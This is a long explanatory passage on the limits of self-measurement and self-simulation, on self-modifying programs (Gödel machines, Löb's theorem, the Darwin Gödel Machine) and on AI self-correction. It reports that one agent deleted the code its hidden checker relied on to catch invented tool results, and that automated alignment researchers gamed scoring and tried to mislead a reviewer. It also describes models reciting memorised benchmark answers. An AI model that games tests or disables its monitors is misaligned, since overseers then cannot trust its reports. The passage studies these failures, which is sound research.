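In an exchange about the dissertation, Evron (2009) objected that the same doubt applies to components above and below the compiler, so people eventually have to take something on faith. Wheeler replied that "compiler" could reasonably include other components. For example, if the second compiler runs on a different operating system and processor, a hidden defect in the original operating system or processor would escape the comparison only if the replacements produced the same false result.

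## Physical limits on measuring and simulating oneself (1995–2026)

Wheeler's method works because programmers can bring in a second compiler that the first one didn't make. Some questions in physics allow no such outside reference, because a theory that applies to the whole universe also applies to the people and instruments that test it. In 1995 Thomas Breuer, then at the University of Cambridge, proved a theorem about what such observers can measure. It supports Popper's argument that a machine can't keep a complete and current description of itself. Almost thirty years later, the physicist David Wolpert proved that a computer can calculate the complete state of a world that contains it. The two results don't conflict, because the calculation always finishes too late to describe the present.

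### One reading for two states

Suppose a warning lamp shows the position of a switch with a short delay, so the lamp is still on just after someone turns the switch off. If we treat the lamp and the switch as one system, "lamp on, switch on" and "lamp on, switch off" are different states, but the lamp is the same in both. So the lamp can't show which state the system is in.

Breuer's theorem applies to an observer who is part of the measured system, so that every state of the system includes a state of the observer. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* summarises the theorem as saying that the observer can't distinguish two states of the system that leave the observer in the same state, and that every nontrivial case has at least one such pair. The observer can't distinguish them because its only record of a result is its own state. If that state is the same in both cases, the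 observer must reach the same conclusion in both, and a conclusion that picks out one of them is wrong in the other.

For a machine made of ten switches, this adds little to the counting argument. But physicists describe positions and speeds with quantities that can take infinitely many values. Counting alone doesn't settle that case, because an infinite collection can match a part of itself one to one, as Royce's map showed.

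Suppose a system consists of a pointer, which is the observer, and a dial. Each can show any whole number. There are as many pairs of whole numbers as there are whole numbers, so a code book could give every pair its own number. Say that 52 is the code for "pointer at 2, dial at 7". To record that state, the pointer has to move from 2 to 52, so the record is correct about the past state but not the present one. A pointer at 52 can correctly record the present state only if 52 is the code for a pair with the pointer at 52. That pair includes only one dial reading, and the dial may show others.

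Breuer's result holds whether the laws of nature are deterministic or involve chance. It does not apply if the observer's state determines the state of everything else, as in the ten-switch machine whose self-model copied the other three switches.

An outside observer doesn't have this problem. A second pointer, separate from the first pointer and the dial, can move to 52 without changing the state it records. But the second pointer can't distinguish all the states of a larger system that includes it. Any part of the universe may have an observer that can measure it completely, but the universe as a whole has none.

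### What an instrument misses about its own measurement

In quantum mechanics, an instrument can also fail to detect how it is connected to what it has measured. After it measures whether an electron's spin is up or down, the electron and the instrument might be in one of two matching states, "spin up, reading up" or "spin down, reading down", with equal probability. Or they might be in a superposition, a quantum combination of both states that can produce interference effects. The instrument by itself has the same statistical description in either case.

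*Relational Quantum Measurements, Information and State Collapse* describes a quantity that belongs to the electron and the instrument together. Its average is zero in the coin-toss case and generally not zero in the superposition. An outside observer can measure this quantity, but the instrument can't, because measuring it is incompatible with the instrument's own measurement of the electron. Breuer (1996), in *Subjective decoherence in quantum measurements*, concluded that an instrument may systematically misidentify the superposition as the coin toss.

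Svozil points out that a measurement must exchange whole quanta, the smallest units of energy or other quantities, which also restricts how well a quantum system can inspect itself. Moore's box with two buttons showed a similar effect without quantum physics. *Quantum-Mechanical Self-Measurement* (1998) argues that we could predict and measure the values of two incompatible quantities but could not know both values at the same time.

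### A question with no right answer

Breuer's limit concerns the full state, but most practical questions can be answered with much less. In 2008 Wolpert published a limit that applies even to single yes-or-no questions. His "inference device" has a setup, which determines the question it has to answer, and a conclusion, which is yes or no. The device can answer a question if its conclusion is right in every possible history of the universe in which it has the setup for that question. This definition covers calculating, observing and remembering because it doesn't depend on how the device reaches its conclusion.

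A device that answers yes by lighting a lamp and no by leaving it dark cannot correctly answer the question "Will your lamp stay dark?" Lighting the lamp means it will stay dark, and leaving it dark means it will light, so both answers are false. More speed or memory would not help, nor would the ability to solve the halting problem. Unlike the contrary machine, this device needs no part that reverses its forecasts, because the question has the same effect.

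Two devices also can't both be completely reliable about each other. Suppose each device lights its lamp to answer yes and leaves it dark to answer no. We ask device A whether B's lamp will light, and we ask B whether A's lamp will stay dark. If A is right, the lamps match, and if B is right, they differ. The proof assumes that we can choose the two questions independently. A can still always be right about B, as long as B is sometimes wrong about A.

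These impossible questions are very specific. A second lamp on the same device could correctly indicate that the first lamp will stay dark, like the second cell in the contrary machine. So Wolpert's limit guarantees that every device has some question it can't answer correctly, but that question may have nothing to do with the faults the device needs to find.

### Adding a monitor

In *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* (2024), Fields, Glazebrook and Levin argued that adding a component to watch a system's other components never produces a complete representation of the whole system.

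They assume a finite system that exchanges a limited number of bits with its surroundings across a boundary. Most of the system's internal parts are not directly involved in the exchange, and the system and its surroundings are not entangled, so each has a definite state of its own. They also assume that a measurement needs a physical standard of comparison, such as a metre stick, which they call a quantum reference frame. This frame gives a measurement its meaning but, unlike the reference that repair needs, it need not specify the system's correct condition. The number of internal parts in such a frame is greater than the number of bits it reads from the boundary.

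Their theorem states that a system can't use one of these frames to find out how large the frame is, how much of the boundary it reads, or how it responds to every input. The same holds for any other frame in the system. A monitor has the same limits, and so does a monitor of that monitor. Fields and colleagues conclude that a system can always receive some inputs it can't predict, however many layers of monitoring it adds.

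Their claim that a frame reads too few bits to count its own parts holds only if it has to read all the parts at once. Writing down a number takes far fewer bits than there are things to count. Ten bits can hold the number 1,000, even though they can't show the settings of a thousand switches. So a component could receive a correct report of its own size.

Moore's work gives the claim better support. Fields and colleagues note that each component is a black box to the others, so Moore's limit on identifying an unknown machine by experiment applies. However, his exception for machines we already know enough about also applies, and designers often have that knowledge. Fields and colleagues also use Rice's theorem to argue that even a component's program wouldn't generally be enough to determine what the component does. But the theorem assumes unlimited memory and their systems are finite, so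 the obstacle is the amount of computation needed to check every case.

Fields and colleagues conclude in their abstract that systems can't, in general, test their own self-models. The four-legged robot relied on the floor and gravity to test its self-models, which fits their statement that systems can learn self-models only "under environmental supervision". They also accept that incomplete self-models can be useful. But they go further than the theorem when they call self-knowledge "fundamentally confabulatory", because a model that leaves things out may still be right about what it includes.

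Fields and colleagues give the example of a neural network in training. A controller switches the network between a processing mode, in which it processes an example, and a training mode, in which it adjusts the strengths of its connections. Each connection has access only to its own strength, and no unit has access to the overall design. They argue that the network therefore can't represent which mode it is in. A signal from the controller wouldn't help, they argue, because in their description the units process examples only in processing mode, so the signal would always have the same value when it reached them. That conclusion depends on when the signal is sent. If a designer marked every training example but no later input, the mark would reach the units and distinguish training from later use.

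The example of the immune system bears more directly on repair. Immune cells recognise certain molecules and attack whatever carries them. Everything else counts as "self" by default, so the system can remove intruders without a model of the body it protects. But it also cannot detect when its targets include the body's own molecules, and the result is autoimmune disease.

### The case against self-simulation

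All these limits concern what a system can learn by observation or answer on demand. Simulating the whole world, including the computer running the simulation, might seem even harder. Neukart, Indset and colleagues (2022), in *Constraints, observations, and experiments on the simulation hypothesis*, argued that physical and computational limits prevent us from simulating a universe as large and complex as our own. They were considering the idea that we live in a computer simulation, perhaps one in a chain where each simulated world runs the next. They expected that if each computer was smaller than the universe it simulated and obeyed the same laws, the computers would run out of resources, and every simulation further down the chain would stop unless an outside programmer intervened.

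The regress argument, if correct, would rule out self-simulation even for a computer with unlimited memory. A computer that simulates itself has to simulate a copy that is simulating another copy, and so on without end, so it seems it could never finish. Wolpert (2024, revised March 2026) sets out this objection in *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis* and shows why it fails. He compares it to older arguments that no machine could copy itself without destroying itself, which von Neumann refuted with his design for a self-copying machine.

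### A program that allows for itself

Wolpert divides a simplified universe into a computer and its surroundings. The surroundings start in state *w*, and the computer, including its program, starts in state *n*. Time advances in steps, and *g*(*t*, *w*, *n*) is the state of the whole universe, computer included, after *t* steps. The task is to choose a program that will calculate the universe's state after a chosen number of steps, Δ*t*.

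The obvious method is to write a program that calculates *g* and then load it into the computer along with Δ*t*, *w* and *n*. But *n* is the computer's own starting state, so it already has to include the program and everything loaded with it. If *L* stands for the starting state that results from this loading, we need

*n* = *L*(Δ*t*, *w*, *n*).

This is a fixed-point equation because the loading must return *n* unchanged. It isn't clear at first that any *n* satisfies it. Storing a full copy of *n* inside *n* fails for the same reason that a program can't print itself by quoting its whole text.

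The recursion theorem solves the problem. Consider the job "given *w* and the text of any program *n*, calculate *g*(Δ*t*, *w*, *n*)". A program can do this job if *g* is computable. The theorem then provides a program *n*\* that does it with its own text, so that for every *w*,

output of *n*\* given *w* = *g*(Δ*t*, *w*, *n*\*).

If the computer starts with *n*\* and reads *w* from its surroundings, it computes its own program text and then calculates what will happen to a universe whose computer is running that text, which is the universe it is in. Wolpert calls this result the self-simulation lemma. The same *n*\* works for every starting state of the surroundings, and a program can find *n*\* in a finite time. A different Δ*t* generally requires a different program, because the number of steps is built into the text.

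Here the computer calculates what it is doing in the present run. This is more than running a program on a copy of its own text, where, as Wolpert points out, the computer calculates what the program would do with some other input.

The regress stops because each copy covers a shorter period than the one before. Suppose the computer needs 50 steps to simulate one step of the universe, and Δ*t* is 1,000 steps. Simulating that period takes about 50,000 steps. The simulated computer runs for only 1,000 steps, in which it simulates 20 steps of a further copy. Those 20 steps aren't enough for that copy to simulate even one step of another. A step-by-step simulation of a fixed period therefore contains only finitely many copies, although Wolpert sometimes writes of an endless series.

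### Why the result comes late

In this example the computer finishes long after the moment it simulates. Wolpert proves that some delay is unavoidable. He requires the computer to stop when it has the result, with nothing but the result left in its memory. Suppose it could finish by step Δ*t*. Let *m* be the contents of its memory at that step, and let *w*′ be the state of the surroundings. The result has to describe both, so

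*m* = the encoded pair (*w*′, *m*).

But an encoded pair is longer than *m* alone, provided the surroundings have more than one possible state. If *m* has 1,000 bits and *w*′ takes 10, the pair takes at least 1,010 bits, yet it is supposed to be identical to *m*. So the computer can't have finished by step Δ*t*.

Wolpert considers a memory that holds a short program for generating the endless sequence *w*′, *w*′, *w*′ and so on, much as the instruction "Draw within England an exact map of England" describes an endless series of maps. The program would fit in the memory, but nobody could use it to recover the complete state, because the decoding would never end.

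The delay removes the contradiction because the two memories no longer have to be the same. A memory of 1,010 bits at a later step can contain a full copy of the 1,000 bits present at step Δ*t*. In Royce's map example, England could contain a perfect map of itself as it was last year if it had grown enough since then to hold one.

The lemma therefore lets a computer describe its own past state completely, but not predict its future state. It doesn't affect Popper's argument or the contrary machine, because a machine can't act against a result that doesn't exist until after it has acted.

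### Easy ways to meet the definition

Some programs satisfy Wolpert's definition without doing what we would normally call simulation, and he describes several as "cheating". In one, the computer waits until step Δ*t* and then copies the state of its surroundings into memory instead of calculating it. Wolpert suggests excluding this program by cutting the computer off from its surroundings soon after the start.

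Even then, the computer can store *w*, do nothing but count until step Δ*t*, and then begin work. Its state at that step is easy to describe because its memory holds only *w*, Δ*t* and the counter. It keeps these, adds a few details about its internal settings, and calculates what happened to the surroundings. Its memory then holds the complete state of the universe at step Δ*t*, including the computer's own state.

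Wolpert extends this method so that the computer runs continuously. It computes the state of the universe at one step, stores the result, uses it to compute the state at a later step, and so on. Each result arrives after the step it describes. The computer spends nearly all of this computation on its surroundings, since its own past contents are still in its memory. An ordinary computer that logs its actions uses the same idea, though the log usually omits most details.

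### What a finite machine can use

Wolpert's lemma assumes that time advances in steps, that the laws are deterministic and computable, that the computer's surroundings are finite, and that the computer can always add more memory. The computer also needs the exact starting state of its surroundings, including whoever operates it. Wolpert doesn't claim that our universe meets these conditions. He leaves open whether the quantum no-cloning theorem, which forbids an exact copy of an unknown quantum state, rules out self-simulation at the quantum level. He uses Rice's theorem to show that no general method can identify all the universes that can simulate themselves, though someone might still prove that a particular universe can.

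For a real machine, the condition on memory is the most restrictive. The finished result has to include everything that was in memory at step Δ*t*, plus the state of the surroundings. If a machine was using all of its 1,000 bits of memory at that step, the counting argument applies and the result generally won't fit, though it might if the machine was using only 300. So a machine with fixed memory can fully simulate an earlier state of itself only if it had unused memory at the time, or if that state was regular enough to compress.

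The other restriction is time. Wolpert proves that there must be a delay but leaves its length open. Even a delay of one step makes the result useless for choosing an action at step Δ*t*. If a car's computer has to decide whether to brake within a tenth of a second, it needs a forecast in less time than that. It can get one by leaving itself out of the calculation and simulating only the road ahead, as astronomers do with Jupiter, or by using a rough model of its own brakes and reaction time. A faster computer outside the car could simulate the whole system, including the car's computer, and finish early, if it had the starting state and its result didn't change what the car did.

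A complete simulation can help with repair even if it finishes late. A machine can save its actual state at step 1,000 and later calculate from its starting state what that state should have been. If the two differ, an error occurred in between, and the difference shows which bits to correct. The calculated state serves as an external reference for correcting a bit flipped by a stray charge during the first run, as long as the record of the starting state and the later calculation are undamaged. It doesn't help with a mistake in the program, because the simulated machine would repeat it.

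## Programs that rewrite themselves, from proof to testing (2003–2026)

A machine that corrects mistakes in its own program needs some way to tell whether the new version is better. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed that the machine should prove that a rewrite is useful before making it. Later researchers built programs that test each rewrite instead, so the results depend on the quality of the tests.

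### A machine that proves before it changes

A Gödel machine starts with a two-part program. One part interacts with the outside world, for example by controlling a robot, and needn't be very good at it. The other part searches for proofs. The designer also supplies a utility function, a formula for how good a situation is, such as the total reward expected over the machine's remaining lifetime.

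The proof searcher looks for a rewriting program and a proof that running it now has higher expected utility than leaving the software as it is. When it finds both, the machine runs the rewriting program, which may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

Suppose a machine has a million steps left, needs ten steps per task and earns one point for each task. Without a rewrite, it earns 100,000 points. A rewrite that takes 1,000 steps and halves the time per task would raise the total to 199,800. But comparing these totals doesn't prove that the rewrite is worth making, because leaving the software alone also leaves the proof searcher running. If 10,000 more steps of searching would turn up a similar rewrite that needs only four steps per task, waiting would earn more than 247,000 points. A first rewrite that deleted the proof searcher would then be a mistake.

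Because the proof must account for such alternatives, Schmidhuber could show that every rewrite the machine carries out is globally optimal, meaning that running it is worth more than waiting for anything the same searcher would find later. His theorem assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent, since the machine could use inconsistent axioms to prove any rewrite useful.

The search can be extremely slow. It tries many programs that write proofs and gives longer ones a smaller share of the time. If there are ten possible instructions and the program that finds the proof is 20 instructions long, the search can take around 10²⁰ times as long as running that program alone.

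### What the proofs take on trust

The machine's proofs start from axioms that describe its hardware, its initial program, its surroundings, the resources its actions use and its utility function. Describing the initial program inside that program isn't circular, as the two-line Python program showed.

The machine may also read part of its memory and add the contents to a proof as a fact. But some values, such as the pointer to the current instruction, change while the machine reads them, so it first checks whether reading would disturb the value and adds nothing if it would. Sometimes it can deduce the value from its program instead, much as we can identify Moore's two-button box if we already know enough about it.

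All of this relies on the axioms. Suppose they state that the hardware always adds correctly, but a worn circuit sometimes drops a digit. A proof that a rewrite doubles the machine's reward could then be valid, yet its conclusion could be false for this machine. Schmidhuber accepts that physical hardware makes errors and suggests using probabilities in the axioms, but the proofs then depend on those probabilities being correct.

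The utility function has the same role as the thermostat's dial. A Gödel machine may replace this function only if it can prove that the new one is better according to the old one. If the designer made a mistake in the original function, the machine evaluates every proposed correction by that mistaken standard.

The machine also ignores any improvement it can't prove. Schmidhuber thinks this shouldn't worry us, because without a proof "humans cannot do much either." That seems wrong, since people can try out a change and measure the result. He has a better reply to the objection that Rice's theorem makes nearly all improvements unprovable. The theorem concerns behaviour on infinitely many inputs, and a machine that runs for a limited time will receive only finitely many.

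### Löb's theorem

Proof becomes harder when a rewrite replaces the proof searcher. The machine then has to prove that the new searcher will make good decisions, although those decisions will depend on proofs that nobody has found yet. A theorem published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955 limits what the machine can prove.

Let T be a formal system with enough arithmetic, and let P be any statement. Löb's theorem states that T proves "if T proves P, then P is true" only when T already proves P. We might expect T to prove this implication for every P, since it seems to express only that T is reliable.

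Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second theorem, which says that no consistent system of this sort proves its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P is true." Add the axiom "P is false" to T and call the new system T⁺. T⁺ proves that T doesn't prove P. But if T doesn't prove P, adding "P is false" to T can't lead to a contradiction, because a contradiction would give a proof of P in T. This reasoning can be carried out within T⁺, so T⁺ proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, T⁺ must then be inconsistent. So "P is false" contradicts T, which means that T proves P.

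For example, let P be "1 = 2." If T proved "if T proves that 1 = 2, then 1 = 2," it would also prove that 1 = 2.

### Why an agent can't approve a successor like itself

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to self-modifying programs in 2013. They considered an agent that builds a successor with the same goals. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes this as the agent "tiling itself." Before building the successor, the agent has to establish that it will act well.

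Suppose a program controls the valves of a water tank. It opens a valve only after proving in T that doing so is safe, meaning that the tank won't overflow. An engineer proposes to replace it with a faster program that follows the same rule and also uses T. The old program will hand over control only if it can prove in T that everything the new one does will be safe.

The new program opens valve 7 only if T proves that opening valve 7 is safe, and the old program can prove this from the new program's text. To conclude that opening valve 7 is safe, the old program must also prove "if T proves that opening valve 7 is safe, then it is safe." By Löb's theorem, T proves this conditional only if T already proves that opening valve 7 is safe.

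So the old program can't approve the new one just because it uses T. It has to prove for itself that opening valve 7 is safe, and do the same for every other action the new program might take. This defeats the purpose of building a successor that can find proofs the old program can't. Even if T proves that opening valve 7 is dangerous, the old program can't use this kind of reasoning to rule out that the new one will open it. It would have to prove that T doesn't also prove the action safe, which would also prove that T is consistent.

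If T proves only true statements, both programs are still safe, and an engineer who trusts T can see that. But the engineer is assuming something about T that T can't prove.

The same problem arises when a Gödel machine replaces its proof searcher. Schmidhuber writes that a proof of a rewrite's usefulness automatically covers all the later rewrites it affects. That is true, but Löb's theorem rules out one obvious way for the machine to get such a proof.

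### Partial ways round the obstacle

One solution is to let the old program use a stronger system than its successor. Let T₁ be T plus the assumption that whatever T proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ plus the same assumption about T₁, and so on. A program that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, which can approve one that uses T₈. But each successor uses a weaker system than the program that built it, so after ten replacements the latest program uses T and can't approve another in this way.

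A designer could instead let the old program approve any successor that provably follows the same rule. T can prove this from the successor's text. But approval would then depend on the rule, not on whether the tank overflows. The old program would also reject a successor with a better rule or a stronger proof system.

A system could also keep a small part of the old program as a permanent checker. The successor sends it each proposed action with a proof, and the checker allows the action only if the proof is valid. Checking a proof usually takes much less work than finding one. However, the successor has to submit every action, and this method gives no way to approve a replacement for the checker.

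Letting an agent trust its successors completely can also go wrong. Yudkowsky gave the example of an agent that must press a button once, on any day it likes. If today's agent can prove that tomorrow's will make sure someone presses the button, it need not press it today. Every later agent can reason the same way, so nobody ever presses the button and the proof was wrong.

### Agents inside the world they model

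In Schmidhuber's design, the machine is separate from its environment, which affects it only through its inputs. A falling brick may appear in the camera image, but it can't change the program. In their work on embedded agency (2018–2019), Demski and Garrabrant argued that real agents are instead embedded in the world they act in. An embedded agent is smaller than that world and made of parts that the world can damage.

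They contrasted it with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. As Schmidhuber describes it, AIXI can consider every computable environment, weigh each by how well it fits AIXI's experience, and choose the action with the highest predicted reward. This generally requires unlimited computation. No computable environment could contain AIXI, so it never has to model a world that includes itself.

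An embedded agent doesn't have this advantage. By the earlier counting argument, it generally can't hold an exact model of the full state of a world that includes it, but many guarantees about learning assume that one of the learner's models is exactly right. Suppose a learner has 1,024 models that each give definite predictions, and one of them is perfect. If it always predicts what most of the models that haven't yet made a mistake predict, each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of them, so it can make at most ten mistakes.

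Without a perfect model, that guarantee disappears. Suppose a learner considers only two models of a coin, one with a 60 percent chance of heads and one with 40 percent, but the coin is fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first model by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. A learner that starts with even odds will give the first model odds of about 58 to 1 whenever heads are ahead by ten. If the tosses go on long enough, heads and tails will each get ten ahead many times, so the learner will keep switching between near certainty in one wrong model and near certainty in the other.

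An embedded agent can use rougher models, such as the leading digits of the counter, but it may still lack the time to work out what they imply, including what it will conclude tomorrow. It therefore needs a way to assign probabilities to claims whose truth is already determined but that it can't yet work out.

### A market in mathematical claims

Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues described such a method in *Logical Induction* (2016). It works like a betting market. Each mathematical claim has a price between 0 and 1, which serves as its probability. A share in the claim pays 1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. A separate program keeps a growing list of proved claims, which the prices must reflect.

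The traders in this market are programs that read the prices and place bets. The method must set prices so that no trader whose calculations are reasonably quick can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. For example, if a claim and its negation both cost 0.60, a trader can sell a share in each for a total of 1.20 and pay out only 1. A trader who could do this every day would make unlimited profits without risk, so the prices of a claim and its negation must eventually add up to about 1.

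Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that such a market comes to set its current prices as if its later ones were reliable. For example, on the assumption that a claim's price will be above 0.9 next year, today's probability for the claim should be at least about 0.9. If it were only 0.5, a trader could buy a share today at that price, with the purchase cancelled unless next year's price is above 0.9, and then sell the share at a profit. The exact theorem uses a gradual cut-off instead of a sharp one at 0.9, and the possible error shrinks toward zero over time.

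The market can also price claims about its own current prices, such as "today's price for this claim is below 0.5." If the price is clearly below 0.5, the claim is true and buyers profit, and if it is clearly above, the claim is false and sellers profit. The price therefore approaches 0.5 over time, and whether the claim is true on a given day depends on differences too small for the traders to exploit. Like the forecasts of 49 and 51 percent for the contrary machine, a price this close to 0.5 is almost no help in predicting the answer.

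Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this kind of trust because the market assigns probabilities instead of producing proofs. Those probabilities can even approach 1 for the claim that the market's axioms lead to no contradiction within any particular computable number of steps.

The theorems describe what happens in the limit and don't give a day by which the prices will be accurate. The algorithm is also far too slow to use. It searches through possible sets of prices and checks each against the possible combinations of true and false claims. For 300 claims, there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations.

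The trust also depends on two things the market can't check. If the program that lists proved claims starts from a false axiom, the prices will come to reflect that axiom. The theorem also assumes that the same undamaged algorithm will calculate next year's prices, so it gives a system no reason to trust its later beliefs after a fault in that algorithm, or to trust that a different successor will act well.

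### From proof to measurement

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. They argued that, in practice, most changes to an AI system can't be proved useful. For example, a tool for running tests might seem certain to help a program that writes code, but it might make the language model inside the program perform worse. No one has axioms that settle whether the tool helps, but it is easy to try the program with it and see.

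The system begins with one coding agent, a Python program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. It keeps an archive of agents and, in each of 80 rounds, chooses one, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The language model then examines records of that agent's attempts at a set of programming problems and proposes an improvement. The agent makes the change in a copy of its own code, and the system tests the new version. If the new version runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

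On problems from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, the best score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent. On 50 problems from Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.0 to 38.0 percent. On the full Polyglot set, the corresponding scores were 14.2 and 30.7 percent. We would expect a smaller gain there if the winning agent had been partly lucky on the problems used to select it, but the gain is still large.

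The changes were fairly ordinary. Agents gained tools for viewing particular lines of a file and replacing short pieces of text, and they began to make several attempts at a problem and pick the best. The changes also helped with a different language model and on a different benchmark. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the improved agent solved 59.5 percent of the SWE-bench problems, compared with 19.0 percent for the original agent. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score.

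Self-modification seems to have contributed to progress, which soon slowed when Zhang and colleagues had the original agent make all the changes. Allowing weaker agents into the archive also helped, since the line that led to the best SWE-bench agent included two drops in score.

The agents could rewrite their own code, but not the language model, the tests or the procedure for choosing parents. The tests served as an external reference because an agent that made a bad change to itself couldn't also change the problems that would reveal it.

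A smaller experiment shows what can happen without this separation. The language model sometimes wrote out the results of a tool it had never run, and Zhang and colleagues used the same system to look for a remedy. The agent's code added markers whenever it used a tool, and a hidden checking program, which the agent couldn't reach, looked for imitations of these markers in the model's text. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by reducing the problem. Another scored the full 2 after only two rewrites by deleting the code that added the markers, although it had been told not to change them. The model could still invent results, but the checker no longer detected them.

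### When the test is wrong

A test that is safe from tampering can still be a bad standard. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the problem collection that the Darwin Gödel Machine used. OpenAI had helped create it in 2024, after experts reviewed 1,699 problems to remove defective ones. The audit examined 138 of the remaining 500, chosen because OpenAI's model o3 hadn't solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one.

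They found serious defects in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4 percent). In 49 cases the tests required particular details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests, for example, required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the problem description. In another 26 cases the tests checked for features that weren't in the description, and the other seven had various defects. If all 82 were impossible to solve from their descriptions, the highest honest score on the collection would be 83.6 percent, 2.7 points above the best published score at the time, 80.9 percent.

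Some models' training data had also included the answers. OpenAI found that for some problems, every leading model it tested could reproduce the original correction or exact details of the description. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a setting called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning included the detail that a later version of the software had introduced this setting.

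Both defects can lead a program that rewrites itself to make bad choices. The tests can reject a change that helps it solve problems in a new way, and reward one that helps it recall published answers. The Darwin Gödel Machine's results are probably still mostly genuine, because its language model stayed the same, so the improved agents hadn't memorised any more answers than the original, and their gains carried over to Polyglot. But some changes may have helped the model use answers it had already memorised.

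The engineers found these defects by comparing the tests with the problem descriptions. The agents couldn't have found them by comparing their scores, because they all faced the same tests. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the collection, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels it "Flawed." OpenAI recommended a newer collection, SWE-Bench Pro, where the share of public problems solved by the best models rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI has since audited that collection too.

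### Systems that change how they improve

The Darwin Gödel Machine also assumes that an agent better at programming problems will be better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that the two abilities don't always match. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), their system chooses which agents to develop using a measure based on a whole family of descendants. The same survey describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its tools while working on a problem instead of between rounds of testing.

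Other systems can change the improvement procedure as well. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) lists Gödel Agent and Hyperagents among them. They are closer to Schmidhuber's original idea, but they don't require a proof. A bad change can also affect how the system makes later changes, so a reliable test outside the editable code becomes more important.

### Automated alignment researchers

The same approach can improve other AI systems. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used Claude Opus 4.8 agents to look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of smaller language models. These included deception, invented facts, and sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's mistaken belief.

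For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, write it up and submit the code to an automated monitor. If the monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes and sent it to a separate program for scoring. Nearly three quarters of the methods trained a model partly on its own outputs.

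The score combined three to five benchmarks, or standard sets of tests. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how much the method had closed the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. They then took the geometric mean, which for two benchmarks is the square root of the product. Closing 40 percent of one gap and 10 percent of the other gives 20 percent, but closing 60 percent of one and none of the other gives zero, so a method couldn't win by improving on only one benchmark.

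The leading method for each of the ten failures also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They usually reduced the bad behaviour in longer conversations too, where another AI model generated new situations to provoke it. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over in this way.

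Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas, which covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers had up to eight hours each but couldn't test and revise their proposals, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored methods.

The methods also lowered all ten selected models' scores on a test of following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 percentage points. The models still passed the check for lost abilities because it used too few questions to distinguish drops of that size from chance. Chen and colleagues accept that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that abilities stayed the same.

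In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 percent on alignment, compared with 72 percent for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full training. This resembles an agent approving a more capable successor, except that the evidence came from tests and covered only the same ten failures.

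People supplied most of the standard. Chen and colleagues chose the ten failures because researchers had studied them widely and a deployed model might plausibly show them. They took most of the benchmarks from published work and inspected about 25 examples and 25 model answers by hand for each. They kept the unseen benchmarks where the agents' software couldn't reach them.

AI models did much of the checking, however. The monitor that approved the code was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so it may have shared their blind spots. Later monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, agents had imitated the benchmarks in their training data or tried to mislead the reviewer. None of these methods became a reported result, but the count includes only cheating that the monitors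 detected.

The agents also need a benchmark, and Chen and colleagues point out that new or rare failures may not have one. They suggest training a model to predict such failures from those found in earlier AI systems. That model would still be trained on failures that someone had already noticed.

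## Language models that correct their own answers (2023–2026)

The automated researchers got a score for every method they submitted. A language model usually gets no score for its answer, but we can still ask it to check and revise that answer. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction if the model gets no new information, tools or feedback. It seems promising because checking an answer can take much less work than finding it, as with Freivalds's check for matrix products. But the model checking the answer is the one that wrote it, so it may repeat its mistake.

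### The first tests

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer for problems, and then answer again using the review. They allowed up to two rounds of self-correction. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on school mathematics problems and on multiple-choice common-sense questions.

| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | With correct labels |
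|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

The last column repeats the method of some earlier studies that had reported large gains. In those studies, the experimenters compared each answer with the known correct one and stopped as soon as they matched, so the model could not replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

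With labels like these, even random guessing would raise the score. The common-sense questions have five options. If GPT-3.5 had picked at random from the options it hadn't yet tried, without using its reviews, two more tries at the four remaining options would have fixed half of its mistakes on average. That would have raised its score from 75.8 to 87.9 percent, close to the 89.7 percent in the table. So most of the gain in the table could come without any ability to find errors.

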